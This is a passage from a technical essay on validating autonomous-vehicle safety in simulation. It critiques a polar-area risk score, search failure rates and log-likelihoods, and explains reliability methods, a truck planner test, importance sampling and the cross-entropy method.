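| | Intelligent Driver Model | Princeton model | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1.05 | 0.93 | 2.46 |
| Value at risk | 1.30 | 1.09 | 3.42 |
| Conditional value at risk | 1.39 | 1.17 | 4.06 |
| Worst case | 1.52 | 1.30 | 5.60 |
| Search failure rate | 87.7% | 71.6% | 33.1% |
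| First failing run | 12.8 | 89.3 | 16.8 |
| Highest log-likelihood | −155 | −17,417 | −2,584 |

The predictive controller failed in the smallest share of runs, but its collisions were on average more than twice as severe as those of the other two policies. The Princeton model had the mildest collisions and took the longest to fail for the first time.

The averages hide large differences between scenarios. The search made the predictive controller fail in 1.5% of runs at the crossing intersection and 90.8% at the pedestrian crosswalk, so the 33.1% average is far from both. The Princeton model's average log-likelihood of −17,417 comes almost entirely from left turns (−103,398). The averages weight all six scenarios equally, regardless of how often a car would encounter each one on the road.

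Some of the metrics also reached their limits and could not distinguish the policies. With the improved search, both car-following models failed on the first attempt in every run of the highway-stopping scenario. A weaker search might have revealed a difference between them.

### The area that becomes the risk score

To combine the metrics, Moss and colleagues plot them on seven axes arranged around a circle, join the points, and define the risk as the area inside. They first change two metrics so that a higher value always means more risk and no value is negative. They replace the first failing run F with (N − F)/N, where N is the number of runs, and use the likelihood instead of its logarithm. They can also weight each metric. In the main comparison, they gave the three failure metrics a weight of 10, to emphasise how easily a policy fails, and left the cost metrics at 1.

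| Risk score | Intelligent Driver Model | Princeton model | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intersection | 26.2 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
| T-junction, head-on turn | 14.7 | 17.5 | 27.6 |
| T-junction, left turn | 27.6 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| Highway stopping | 72.7 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Highway merging | 21.7 | 20.4 | 24.8 |
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 25.7 | 24.5 | 38.9 |
| All six, weights of 10 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
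| All six, equal weights | 13.2 | 10.1 | 22.9 |

The predictive controller has the lowest overall risk with weights of 10 and the highest with equal weights. Moss and colleagues present this as a reason to let developers or policymakers control the weights. That is fair, since someone has to decide how many mild collisions are as bad as one severe one. But the result also depends on choices in the calculation that are unrelated to anyone's view of safety.

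One of these is the order of the axes. Call the weighted metrics m₁ to m₇. The area of the shape on the polar plot is

½ sin(360°/7) × (m₁m₂ + m₂m₃ + … + m₆m₇ + m₇m₁)

The area calculation multiplies each metric by its neighbours, so two large values add more to the area when they are side by side. For the Intelligent Driver Model's left turns, the seven values are about 1.85, 2.16, 2.22, 2.30, 9.97, 9.99 and 0, and the area is 53.3. Reordering them as 1.85, 9.97, 2.16, 9.99, 2.22, 2.30 and 0 reduces the area to 34.7, although the car and its collisions are the same.

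The published score for this case is neither of these numbers but 27.6. That matches a simpler sum, in which the first and last metrics count half:

½m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅ + m₆ + ½m₇

This is the area under a line chart with the seven points one unit apart. It also reproduces the other published scores, apart from small differences that probably come from averaging over seeds. The order of the metrics still matters because the two at the ends, which are the mean cost and the likelihood in the published order, count half. Swapping the mean cost and the search failure rate would change the left-turn scores from 19.7 to about 18.3 for the Princeton model and from 19.3 to about 19.7 for the predictive controller, reversing their ranking.

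The sum also makes it possible to see how the weights work. Going from equal weights to weights of 10 adds nine times the contribution of the failure metrics, so we can separate that contribution from the rest. If w is the weight on the failure metrics, the overall scores are roughly:

- 6.4 + 6.8w for the Intelligent Driver Model
- 5.8 + 4.3w for the Princeton model
- 21.1 + 1.8w for the predictive controller

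The predictive controller is the riskiest of the three until w reaches about 2.9, and the least risky once w passes about 6.2. Its risk starts high partly because four of the seven metrics describe the same distribution of costs, so a policy's severe collisions are counted several times.

The study is inconsistent about which metrics had the weight of 10. Its text lists the three failure metrics, but the caption of the overall plot lists the mean cost, the likelihood and the ease of failure. The same calculation shows that the text must be correct. For the predictive controller, the change of weights added 16.1 points, but with the weights in the caption, the mean cost and the ease of failure alone would have added about 19.9.

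### One scenario and one axis

The predictive controller scores as the riskiest policy in four of the six scenarios, even with weights of 10, but it has the lowest overall score because of the likelihood axis in the highway-stopping scenario.

Values on this axis are practically zero in most scenarios. The Intelligent Driver Model's highest log-likelihood at the crossing intersection averaged −257, or a likelihood of about 10⁻¹¹¹. In highway stopping, its most likely failure had a likelihood of about 9.8, judging from the published score. This likelihood can exceed 1 because it is a probability density. The speed errors in this scenario have by far the narrowest distribution in the study, and a narrow bell curve has a high peak, so the large number probably results more from the assumed sensor noise than from the car.

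The overall plot appears to use the highest likelihood from any scenario, so the value for all six comes from highway stopping. With a weight of 10 and a factor of one half, this likelihood contributes about 49 of the Intelligent Driver Model's 74.3 points. Without the likelihood axis, the overall scores would be about 25 for the Intelligent Driver Model, 22 for the Princeton model and 34 for the predictive controller, which would again be the riskiest.

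Even a change of units would reverse the ranking. A density measures probability per unit, so recording a speed error in centimetres per second instead of metres per second divides its density by 100. Changing the units of just one speed error in each run would cut the likelihood's contribution to the Intelligent Driver Model's score from 49 points to half a point. Ease of failure, by contrast, hardly distinguishes the policies. It adds between 9 and 10 points to each overall score because every policy's first failure came early in 1,000 runs on average.

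For these reasons the individual metrics are more informative than the combined score. The score of 39.0 has no clear meaning, whereas the individual metrics show that the predictive controller had fewer but harder collisions in these searches. An engineer could act on that finding by limiting the controller's acceleration.

### Limits and later work

Moss and colleagues call their comparison of the policies preliminary. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator and proposed moving to three-dimensional simulators and more realistic driving software. They also suggested trying other measures of cost, such as property damage, and normalising the metrics to make their scales comparable. If done well, normalising would remove the problem with units.

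They had already begun to connect the search to CARLA, an open-source 3D driving simulator. In one failure they found there, the car hit a cyclist because it misperceived the cyclist's position and speed. The search could run at ten times real-time speed because it did not have to generate camera images.

*An Efficient Framework for Modular Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment (MAVRA)* (Moss, 2022) extended this work to two neural networks that drive from camera images, World-on-Rails and NEAT. The disturbances were now faults in the images, such as static noise. Moss also tried importance sampling to choose which scenarios to run, but reported only a small benefit in CARLA.

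The newer framework compares policies by their conditional value at risk instead of a polar area, and gives a run without a collision a cost of zero. This combines frequency and severity without weights, but the choice of α now largely determines how much rare, severe crashes count relative to frequent, mild ones. Suppose one policy crashes in 1% of runs at a cost of 5, and another in 10% of runs at a cost of 1. With α at 0.2, the conditional value at risk is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With α at 0.01, it is 5 for the first and 1 for the second.

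Schlichting and colleagues, who included two members of the original team, focused on reducing the computing time needed for realistic simulation. Their simulated car had a camera and a laser scanner, and they replaced the government's list of situations with ten taken from crash reports involving autonomous vehicles. They ran each scenario in both a detailed simulation and a simplified one, and learned which of 16 settings they could simplify without changing whether the car crashed. This reduced the average time to find a failure by a factor of 18. Like the learned rollouts, their method finds more failures in the same computing time but does not estimate the probability of failure. A later method by Moss, described in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), estimates that probability.

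## What a search failure rate and a log-likelihood can tell

Of the seven measures in the Stanford study, the search failure rate and the highest log-likelihood look most like measures of how probable a crash is. We can check the search failure rate against another experiment by Moss and colleagues. They tested the Intelligent Driver Model in all six scenarios, both with tree search choosing the sensor errors and with random errors. The random runs are plain Monte Carlo sampling, so the share that fails is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the study's disturbance model.

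| Scenario | Failures with random errors | Failures with tree search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 18.9% | 69.7% | 3.7 |
| T-junction, left turn | 10.6% | 74.9% | 7.1 |
| T-junction, head-on turn | 3.2% | 17.1% | 5.4 |
| Highway stopping | 2.2% | 8.6% | 4.0 |
| Crossing intersection | 0.54% | 34.1% | 63 |
| Highway merging | 0.16% | 10.1% | 63 |

An insurer can't convert a search failure rate into a failure probability by dividing by a fixed factor, because the factor ranges from about 4 to 63 across scenarios and can't be known without plain sampling as well. The search also changes the order of the scenarios. With random errors, highway stopping failed four times as often as the crossing intersection, but with tree search it failed only a quarter as often. An engineer who relied on the search failure rate would work on the intersection first.

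Each figure is an average over five random seeds with 1,000 runs each. The tree search results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points at the crossing intersection. If the runs had been independent, it would have been about 1.5 points. A tree search that happens to find a crash early keeps returning to it, so its runs are not independent and the usual margin of error for a percentage is much too narrow. The random runs varied about as much as independent runs should. With only five seeds, the gap between the intersection and highway stopping under tree search is a little more than twice its standard error, so the change in their order is likely but not certain.

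The search failure rate also depends on how good the search is. When Moss and colleagues added learned rollouts, the same driving model failed in 99.3% of runs at the crossing intersection and 99.96% when merging. It crashes in about one merge in 600 or in nearly every merge, depending on how the errors are chosen. A bad search can even produce a rate below the failure probability. In the toy example, the agent that received no bonus for failure learned to produce harmless errors of 1, so its search failure rate would be close to zero.

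Researchers who build tools for generating failures use the search failure rate to judge the tool. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* uses it to measure sample efficiency, and uses two separate metrics to compare the generated failures with the true distribution of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise treats a high rate as a sign that the tool wastes little computation on safe runs. A rate of 100% is therefore a good result for the tool, but the Stanford risk score counts it against the car.

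### Why a log-likelihood is hard to read

The same experiment produced some odd log-likelihoods. In left turns, more than one in ten random runs crashed, yet the most likely crash that tree search found had an average log-likelihood of −44.8, a density of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. In highway stopping, where only one in 46 random runs crashed, the corresponding average was +1.2.

A log-likelihood can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 when the distribution is narrow. Moss and colleagues list a spread of 0.0001 for the speed errors in highway stopping, compared with 0.1 to 2 in the other scenarios. If that figure is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.01, and a speed error near zero has a density of about 40, which adds 3.7 to the log-likelihood. The position errors in left turns have a wide distribution, so their densities are low everywhere and even a harmless run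 has a very negative total log-likelihood.

The log-likelihood also depends on the length of the run, since each step adds a term, and the units determine whether a longer run scores higher or lower. For a position error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a perfect reading adds 1.38 to the log-likelihood if the tester records errors in metres and −3.22 if the tester uses centimetres. The two values differ by the natural logarithm of 100 because there are 100 centimetres in a metre. In metres, a run of 20 perfect readings scores 27.7 and a run of 10 scores 13.8, so the longer run looks more likely. In centimetres, the scores are −64.4 and −32.2, so the shorter run looks more likely.

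If two runs contain the same number of error values, changing the units shifts their total log-likelihoods equally and preserves their order. Changing the variable can reverse the order. Suppose a search finds two crashes, one with a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second and one with a pedestrian walking at 2, and the disturbance model gives the slower speed twice the density of the faster one. A tester could also describe the pedestrians by the time they take to walk one metre. Converting a density from speed to time means multiplying it by the square of the speed, so the faster pedestrian now has twice the density of the slower one. The conversion leaves the probability of a crash unchanged but changes which failure is most likely. Vořechovský (2022) makes the same point about structures in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*.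 After a transformation to normal variables, a different failure may have the highest density.

### When the most likely failure does give a probability

Structural engineers have a way to get from the most likely failure to a failure probability, called the *first-order reliability method*. Vořechovský counts it among the most important results behind modern design codes. As OpenTURNS's *FORM approximation*, a page of documentation for a statistics library, sets out, it has three steps:

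1. Transform the disturbances into independent standard normal variables. For a normal error with mean zero, this means dividing it by its standard deviation.
2. Find the failing point closest to the origin, which represents a run with no errors at all. Engineers call this the *design point*. Density in this space depends only on the distance from the origin, so the design point is also the most likely failure. Call its distance b.
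3. Replace the boundary between safe and failing runs with a flat surface that touches it at the design point. The failure probability is then Φ(−b), the area under the bell curve beyond b.

The last step works because independent standard normal variables have the same distribution in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until one points at the design point. If the boundary is flat, a run fails exactly when its coordinate on that axis exceeds b.

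In the toy example, b is 4. The boundary is a single point, so Φ(−4) exactly equals the failure probability, about 3.2 in 100,000. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), a study of power grids, notes that for normal disturbances b is also the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the most likely failure. This distance has no units, so switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change it.

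The distance from the origin to the closest failure also works much better than the log-likelihood for long runs. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with an independent standard normal error, and the vehicle crashes when the errors add up to more than 40. The closest failing sequence has an error of 0.4 at every step, so its distance from the origin is √(100 × 0.4²) = 4. Since the failure boundary is flat, the failure probability is again 3.2 in 100,000. But the log-likelihood of the most likely failure is −99.9, compared with −8.92 for the one-step vehicle. The densities differ by about 40 orders of magnitude even though the two vehicles are equally likely to fail in a run.

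A typical 100-step run of this vehicle without a crash has a log-likelihood of about −142, so the most likely crash has a far higher density than such a run. Its density is high because its only noise is the small steady error that causes the crash. Real failing runs would also have ordinary noise, and their log-likelihood would average about −150. In *Beyond the Design Point*, Broccardo and Royset warn that the design point describes the boundary of failure rather than a typical failure. They propose reporting a second point that represents the average severity of failures. In the one-step toy example, that point is an error of 4.23.

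### Curved boundaries, several failure regions and many variables

Few real boundaries are flat. FFPACK's *Second order reliability method*, the documentation of another software package, gives a correction for curvature that Breitung published in 1984:

P_fail ≈ Φ(−b) × (1 + k₁b)^(−1/2) × (1 + k₂b)^(−1/2) × …

Each k is the curvature of the boundary at the design point in one direction. When k is negative, the boundary bends around the origin, so many other failures are nearly as probable as the most likely one. For a two-step vehicle with b = 4, the correction raises the estimated failure probability from 3.2 to 4.5 in 100,000 if k is −1/8 and lowers it to 2.6 in 100,000 if k is +1/8. The highest log-likelihood is the same whether k is −1/8, 0 or +1/8.

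Curvature in many directions at once has a much larger effect. Suppose a vehicle crashes whenever the square root of the sum of its squared errors exceeds 4. The closest failures are at distance 4 regardless of the number of errors, so the first-order method always gives 3.2 in 100,000. The true failure probability is 34 in 100,000 with two errors, 10% with ten and 72% with twenty. Breitung's correction doesn't help because it divides by 1 + kb, which is zero here.

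The method also needs to find every region where the vehicle fails. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) analyzes a problem with a curved boundary and two design points, at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. Adding their contributions gives a failure probability of 2.82 in 1,000, close to the 3.02 in 1,000 from 100 million random samples. The closer point alone would give 1.83 in 1,000, about 40% below the sampled value. A search that stops at the most likely failure it has found cannot detect the probability it is missing from other regions. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* therefore divides the failures into local regions and looks for the most likely failure in each.

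Driving simulations have far more variables than these examples. Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, worked out how many variables this kind of approximation can tolerate. In general, d² has to be much smaller than b², where d is one less than the number of variables. At b = 4 that leaves room for hardly any, while a 50-step run with two errors per step has 100. They prove the limit is real with an example whose boundary has no curvature at the design point. The simple estimate there is the same for any number of variables, but the true probability is that estimate multiplied by

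1 − (d² + 2d + 24)/(24b²) + smaller terms

With b = 4 and d = 10, the correction is 38%. With d = 99 it is about 2,600%, so the approximation is unusable. The limit is looser when the boundary is nearly flat, which is why the approximation worked for the 100-step vehicle above.

Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, argue that the method can work in high dimensions, contrary to the common view among reliability engineers. When continuous random noise drives a system, simulating it in finer time steps adds variables, but only a limited number of combinations of these variables noticeably affect the outcome. By using this structure, they got accurate estimates for very large problems, including one about a substance carried by a random fluid flow. Their calculation uses derivatives of the simulation and assumes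 a single most likely failure. They still recommend it as a first step for complicated failure regions, where sampling is also necessary.

A black-box planner provides no derivatives, and its response may change abruptly when it switches from following a vehicle to braking hard. Vořechovský points out that most reliability methods fail entirely when the simulator returns only success or failure. For driving software, the first-order method is probably best used as a rough check on a sampling estimate.

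### The test on a commercial truck planner

Most of the studies so far tested simple driving formulas. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published a test of the planner that Torc Robotics developed for its autonomous trucks. In their highway scenario, a vehicle cuts in close to the truck while random noise shifts the vehicle's perceived position. The noise is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance ahead, and 0.2 metres plus 0.625% of the distance to the side.

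The experiments compared plain sampling with two learned methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling. In diffusion-based sampling, a generative model learns to produce varied noise sequences that cause failures. Each learned method first took 1,000 training runs, which its figures exclude.

| | Plain sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
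| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs that failed | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-likelihood | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average severity (squared relative speed) | – | 165 | 115 |
| Running time | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Only the plain-sampling column gives direct evidence about the failure probability. By the rule of 3/n, 2,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.15% for this scenario and this noise. The search failure rate is more than 600 times that limit for adaptive stress testing and about 20 times for diffusion-based sampling, because both methods choose noise that plain sampling would hardly ever produce. Warner and colleagues also ran the Intelligent Driver Model under plain sampling, and it crashed in 40.1% of runs. Because both planners' failure rates come from plain sampling, the comparison is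 good evidence that the commercial planner is much safer in these simulations.

Before the main test, they tried 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, each with 300 training runs. The search failure rate ranged from 3% to 100%, although the planner stayed the same. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much the search changes after each batch of data, from 0.0003 to 0.001 alone reduced the failure rate from 96% to 3%. The two combinations with a 3% failure rate also had the highest log-likelihoods, −1,186 and −1,885. The searches that crashed the truck most often seem to have done so by using less plausible noise.

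In the main test, diffusion-based sampling found likelier crashes than adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely crashes. Warner and colleagues found one reason by looking at the noise sequences. The noise had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left to cause the collision, but adaptive stress testing first shifted it to the right, which lowered the log-likelihood without helping to cause the collision.

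They also describe the diffusion-based crashes as about as likely as the runs from plain sampling, but those runs have different lengths. A crash ends the run, so its log-likelihood covers only the steps up to that moment, whereas a safe run's log-likelihood covers every step to the end of the simulation. Under their noise model, the errors for a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side have standard deviations of 2 metres and 0.225 metres, and an ordinary pair of errors adds about −2.0 to the log-likelihood. Ordinary noise would therefore produce a total of −1,491 over about 730 steps. The same total over 300 steps would require extraordinary noise, so we can't judge how unusual the noise in the crashes was without knowing how many steps they took.

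Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classified four of the collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, and the other five as planner failures. Counting only those five would lower the search failure rate from about 3% to 1.7%. But the required braking passed the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact, so a planner that had reacted earlier might have avoided some of the four.

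### Does a worst-case noise specification limit the risk?

Warner and colleagues use their noise model to specify the worst acceptable sensor performance. They did not measure the noise of a real sensor. They argue that any sensor meeting the specification makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the simulation. If they are right, a developer could test the planner once and apply the result to any such sensor without modeling each one.

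The argument is sound for the toy vehicle, which crashes whenever the error exceeds 4. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.8 lowers its failure probability from 3.2 in 100,000 to about 3 in 10 million. But the argument assumes that smaller errors are never worse than larger ones, and this can easily be false for driving software. Many systems discard readings that look impossible. Suppose a planner discards readings with position errors above 2 metres but uses the rest, and an error between 1 and 2 metres makes the vehicle crash. With a standard deviation of 4 metres, the failure probability is 9.3%. A better sensor with a standard deviation of 2 metres raises it to 15%, because more of its errors fall between 1 and 2 metres.

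A real sensor's errors also have to be no more persistent than the simulated ones. The noise in the truck test is independent from one step to the next, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A real sensor may have smaller errors that persist, from poor calibration, for example. The 100-step vehicle described earlier crashes when its errors add up to more than 40. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, it crashes in 3.2 runs in 100,000. If a sensor has half that standard deviation but makes the same error at all 100 steps of a run, any error above 0.4 causes a crash, and the failure probability is 21%. This sensor would pass a specification that limits only the standard deviation at each step.

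The specification also covers only the position of the nearest vehicle. A sensor could meet it and still miss a vehicle or misjudge its speed. So the argument is plausible for a planner that responds smoothly to independent position errors, but it needs evidence for each planner. Testers could collect some of this evidence by repeating the simulations with noise at a half and a quarter of the specified size, and with errors that persist for several seconds. More failures under any of these conditions would show that the original noise model was not the worst case.

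### Uses that don't require a probability

An engineer can learn a lot from a simulated crash without knowing its probability. By replaying the same noise in the simulator, the engineer can see when the planner made its mistake. Warner and colleagues made this easier by applying *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in a large dataset, to 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing. They found three groups of crashes and concluded that errors in the perceived distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors. The most influential errors came just before the collision. They then reconstructed a typical noise sequence for each group and fed it back into the simulator, and these sequences caused crashes in every scenario they tried.

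Saved failures are also useful as regression tests, which check that a new version of the software still does what the old one did. The search policy that Warner and colleagues trained on one cut-in distance caused a collision in all 100 runs with the distance 5 metres longer, and in all 100 with it 5 metres shorter. A repair that prevents only the original crash would probably fail under such variations. A new version may also have new weaknesses that old noise sequences won't necessarily reveal. To find them, Moss and colleagues suggest searching for disturbances that make the new version fail and the old one succeed, using the paired search that Lee and colleagues had applied to two aircraft systems. Each disturbance found this way gives developers a specific defect to investigate, even if the disturbance is improbable.

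Comparing two systems by their search failure rates is harder to justify, but it can be informative if both face the same scenarios, disturbance model, search algorithm and number of runs. A large difference then shows that the search breaks one system more easily. That system doesn't necessarily have a higher failure probability, since tree search changed the order of the Stanford scenarios. When comparing log-likelihoods, the tester should also convert each failure to its Mahalanobis distance, or at least use runs of equal length.

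The search settings need as much care as the scenarios. With the wrong learning rate, the truck planner would have appeared to fail in 3% of runs instead of 96%, and a company testing its own product would have little reason to keep looking for a better setting. It would be fairer to tune the search separately for each system with the same computing budget, repeat it with many random seeds, and report the spread of the results along with the average.

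## Importance sampling, which turns failure samples into a probability

Importance sampling corrects each run separately, because no fixed factor converts a search's failure rate into a failure probability. The tester draws runs from a proposal distribution that makes failures common, then weights each run by its likelihood under the disturbance model divided by its likelihood under the proposal. A failure that the proposal made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

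To calculate the weight, the tester needs the run's probability density under the proposal. A trained policy that draws its disturbances from a normal distribution provides this density. Tree search doesn't provide it, because it chooses each run based on earlier ones, so its failures are hard to reweight.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Write q(x) for the density of the proposal and w(x) = p(x)/q(x) for the weight of a run. After N independent runs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ from the proposal, the estimate is

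P̂ = (1/N) × [F(x⁽¹⁾) w(x⁽¹⁾) + … + F(x⁽ᴺ⁾) w(x⁽ᴺ⁾)]

A safe run adds zero and a failing run adds its weight. The expected contribution of one run is

E_q[F(x) w(x)] = ∫ F(x) (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = P_fail

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels, provided that q(x) > 0 wherever F(x) p(x) > 0. The proposal must therefore be able to produce every failure that the disturbance model can produce. If it can't produce some of them, the integral leaves those out, and the estimate will be too low on average no matter how many runs the tester adds.

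All proposals that meet the condition have the same average, so the tester should choose one with a low variance. The best possible choice is the disturbance model restricted to failures:

q*(x) = F(x) p(x) / P_fail

Every run then fails and has a weight of exactly P_fail, so a single run gives the right answer. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, this proposal can't be used because its formula contains the probability we are trying to find. We would also have to know in advance which disturbances cause failure. Practical methods try to approximate this proposal.

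In the toy example, where the vehicle collides when a standard normal error exceeds 4, a reasonable proposal is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The weight is then exp(8 − 4x), which is about 1 in 3,000 for an error of 4 and 6 in a million for an error of 5. Half of the runs fail. Each failure contributes its weight and each safe run contributes zero, so the average contribution is the failure probability, 3.2 in 100,000. The variance of one contribution is about 4.5 times the square of its mean, so a relative error of 10% takes about 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

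Making failures more frequent does not necessarily improve the estimate. If we centre the proposal on 7 instead of 4, 99.9% of runs fail, but reducing the error to 10% now takes about 36,000 runs. Most of the failure probability lies just above 4, where this proposal rarely samples, and the few runs that land there have far larger weights than the rest. A search with a failure rate near 100% may have the same problem.

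### Failures that the sampler never visits

Suppose the toy vehicle also collides when the error falls below −4.2. These extra failures have a probability of 1.3 in 100,000, which raises the total to 4.5 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about them and samples around 4 will still estimate about 3.2 in 100,000 from 450 runs, with a calculated relative error of about 10%. The estimate misses 30% of the risk, and the tester can't tell this from the data.

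The proposal meets the condition for unbiasedness, since a normal distribution has positive density everywhere. But its chance of producing an error below −4.2 is about 1 in 10¹⁶ per run. Such a run would have a weight of at least 59 billion. The average is correct only if it includes these runs, and in practice the tester will never see one.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this happens generally for a proposal centred on one of two failure regions. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the sample stays modest. A small reported error is therefore weak evidence that an importance sampling estimate is right, since it measures only how much the weights of the sampled failures vary and doesn't account for failures the sample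 missed.

A tester who knows about both regions can easily fix this with a proposal that draws half its runs around 4 and half around −4.2, which needs about 550 runs for a 10% error. Finding all the regions is the hard part, and failing to do so is the main weakness of the searches described earlier.

### Why the weights collapse over long runs

A driving simulation has many steps, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step:

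w(x) = [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [p(x₂)/q(x₂)] × … × [p(x_T)/q(x_T)]

Small mismatches in the proposal compound over the steps of a simulation. The vehicle from the previous section crashes when 100 independent standard normal errors add up to more than 40. A proposal that shifts every error by 0.4 and leaves the spread at 1 needs about 450 runs, the same as in the one-step example. If the proposal also increases the spread to 1.2, the requirement rises to about 560 runs for the one-step vehicle and about 84,000 for the 100-step vehicle. With 200 steps and the same failure probability, it would be about 11 million runs, more than plain sampling needs.

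*Weight collapse* occurs when a few runs have nearly all the weight and the rest barely affect the estimate. A tester who does too few runs will usually miss the high-weight runs and underestimate the failure probability.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that roughly exp(D) runs are necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the proposal. This divergence is the average of log(target density/proposal density) over draws from the target. For estimating a failure probability, the target is the ideal proposal q*. Divergences add up over the steps of a run, so each step multiplies the required number of runs. If each of 100 steps contributes 0.1, D is 10 and the tester needs about 22,000 runs.

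*Beyond exponential tilting*, a 2026 paper that applies this result to rare events, describes a proposal for which the variance is infinite but the divergence is finite. The same happens in the toy example when we sample around 4 with a spread of 0.5. The infinite variance comes from errors beyond 7, which this proposal produces about once in a billion runs, so nearly all estimates from it would be good.

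### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely know where to centre a proposal. The *cross-entropy method* finds out by moving it towards failure in rounds. It needs a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean, and a graded measure of safety, such as the smallest time-to-collision during a run. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at the start is usually the disturbance model, and record how dangerous each one was.
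2. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous runs pass, for example the worst 1% or 10%. Once that share of runs reaches the real failure threshold, use the real one.
3. Weight the runs that passed by p(x)/q(x), so that they represent the disturbance model.
4. Choose the parameters that give these weighted runs the highest average log density. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this means moving the mean to their weighted average. Some versions move only part of the way, to keep one unlucky batch from throwing the search off.

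After the last round, the tester draws new runs from the final proposal and calculates the importance sampling estimate from them. Corso and colleagues describe the fitting step as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal to the family. This divergence also determines how many runs are needed.

With very large batches and a threshold at the worst 10%, the toy example takes three rounds. The first batch has a temporary threshold of 1.28, and the average error above it is 1.76, so the proposal's mean moves to 1.76. The next threshold is 3.04, and the mean moves to 3.32. In the third round, more than a tenth of the runs pass the real threshold of 4, so that threshold is used and the mean settles at 4.23. This proposal also needs about 450 runs to estimate the failure probability with a 10% relative error.

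Researchers used the method on simple driving models before 2018. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) combined it with importance sampling for a car that cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives a concrete example of the temporary threshold. In that simulation, a crash occurs when the gap between the cars, or the time-to-collision, reaches zero. The earlier rounds, with 1,000 runs each, count a run as a failure as soon as either measure falls to a chosen positive value.

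The family of distributions limits which failures the method can find. A single normal distribution can't cover two distant failure regions without also covering the space between them, so it often covers only one.

### O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018: a whole driving system on a highway

O'Kelly and colleagues extended the method from two-dimensional models to a photorealistic simulator that could test perception and control together. Their scenario has six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, one of them driven by the system under test. The disturbances are the starting positions, angles and speeds of the vehicles, plus 404 weights in the neural network that drives the other five. They count about 500 dimensions in total.

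With so many dimensions, weight collapse was a serious risk, so they kept the proposal close to the disturbance model. For example, it could shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01. This kept the importance weights manageable and the simulated drivers fairly realistic, but it also limited how often the proposal could produce dangerous situations.

They tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on a laser scanner and one that also used camera images. These are the estimated probabilities per 100,000 runs that the time-to-collision falls below each threshold, with standard errors:

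| System | Threshold | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 0.14 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
| Laser scanner | 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Laser scanner | 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 |
| Laser scanner | 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| Camera | 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| Camera | 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
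| Camera | 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

For the laser-scanner system, plain sampling had 1.3 million runs and the cross-entropy method 100,000. For the camera system, both had 50,000.

The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, which is the speedup the study is known for, but its gain in precision depended on the threshold. With 100,000 runs per method on the laser-scanner system, it reduced the standard error from 1.4 to 0.9 per 100,000 at a threshold of 0.14 but gave no improvement at 0.20. This comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the proposal. Simulations of the camera system were about 15 times slower, so the computing budget allowed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs to learn its proposal. The settings tuned on the laser-scanner system still produced a good proposal for the camera system.

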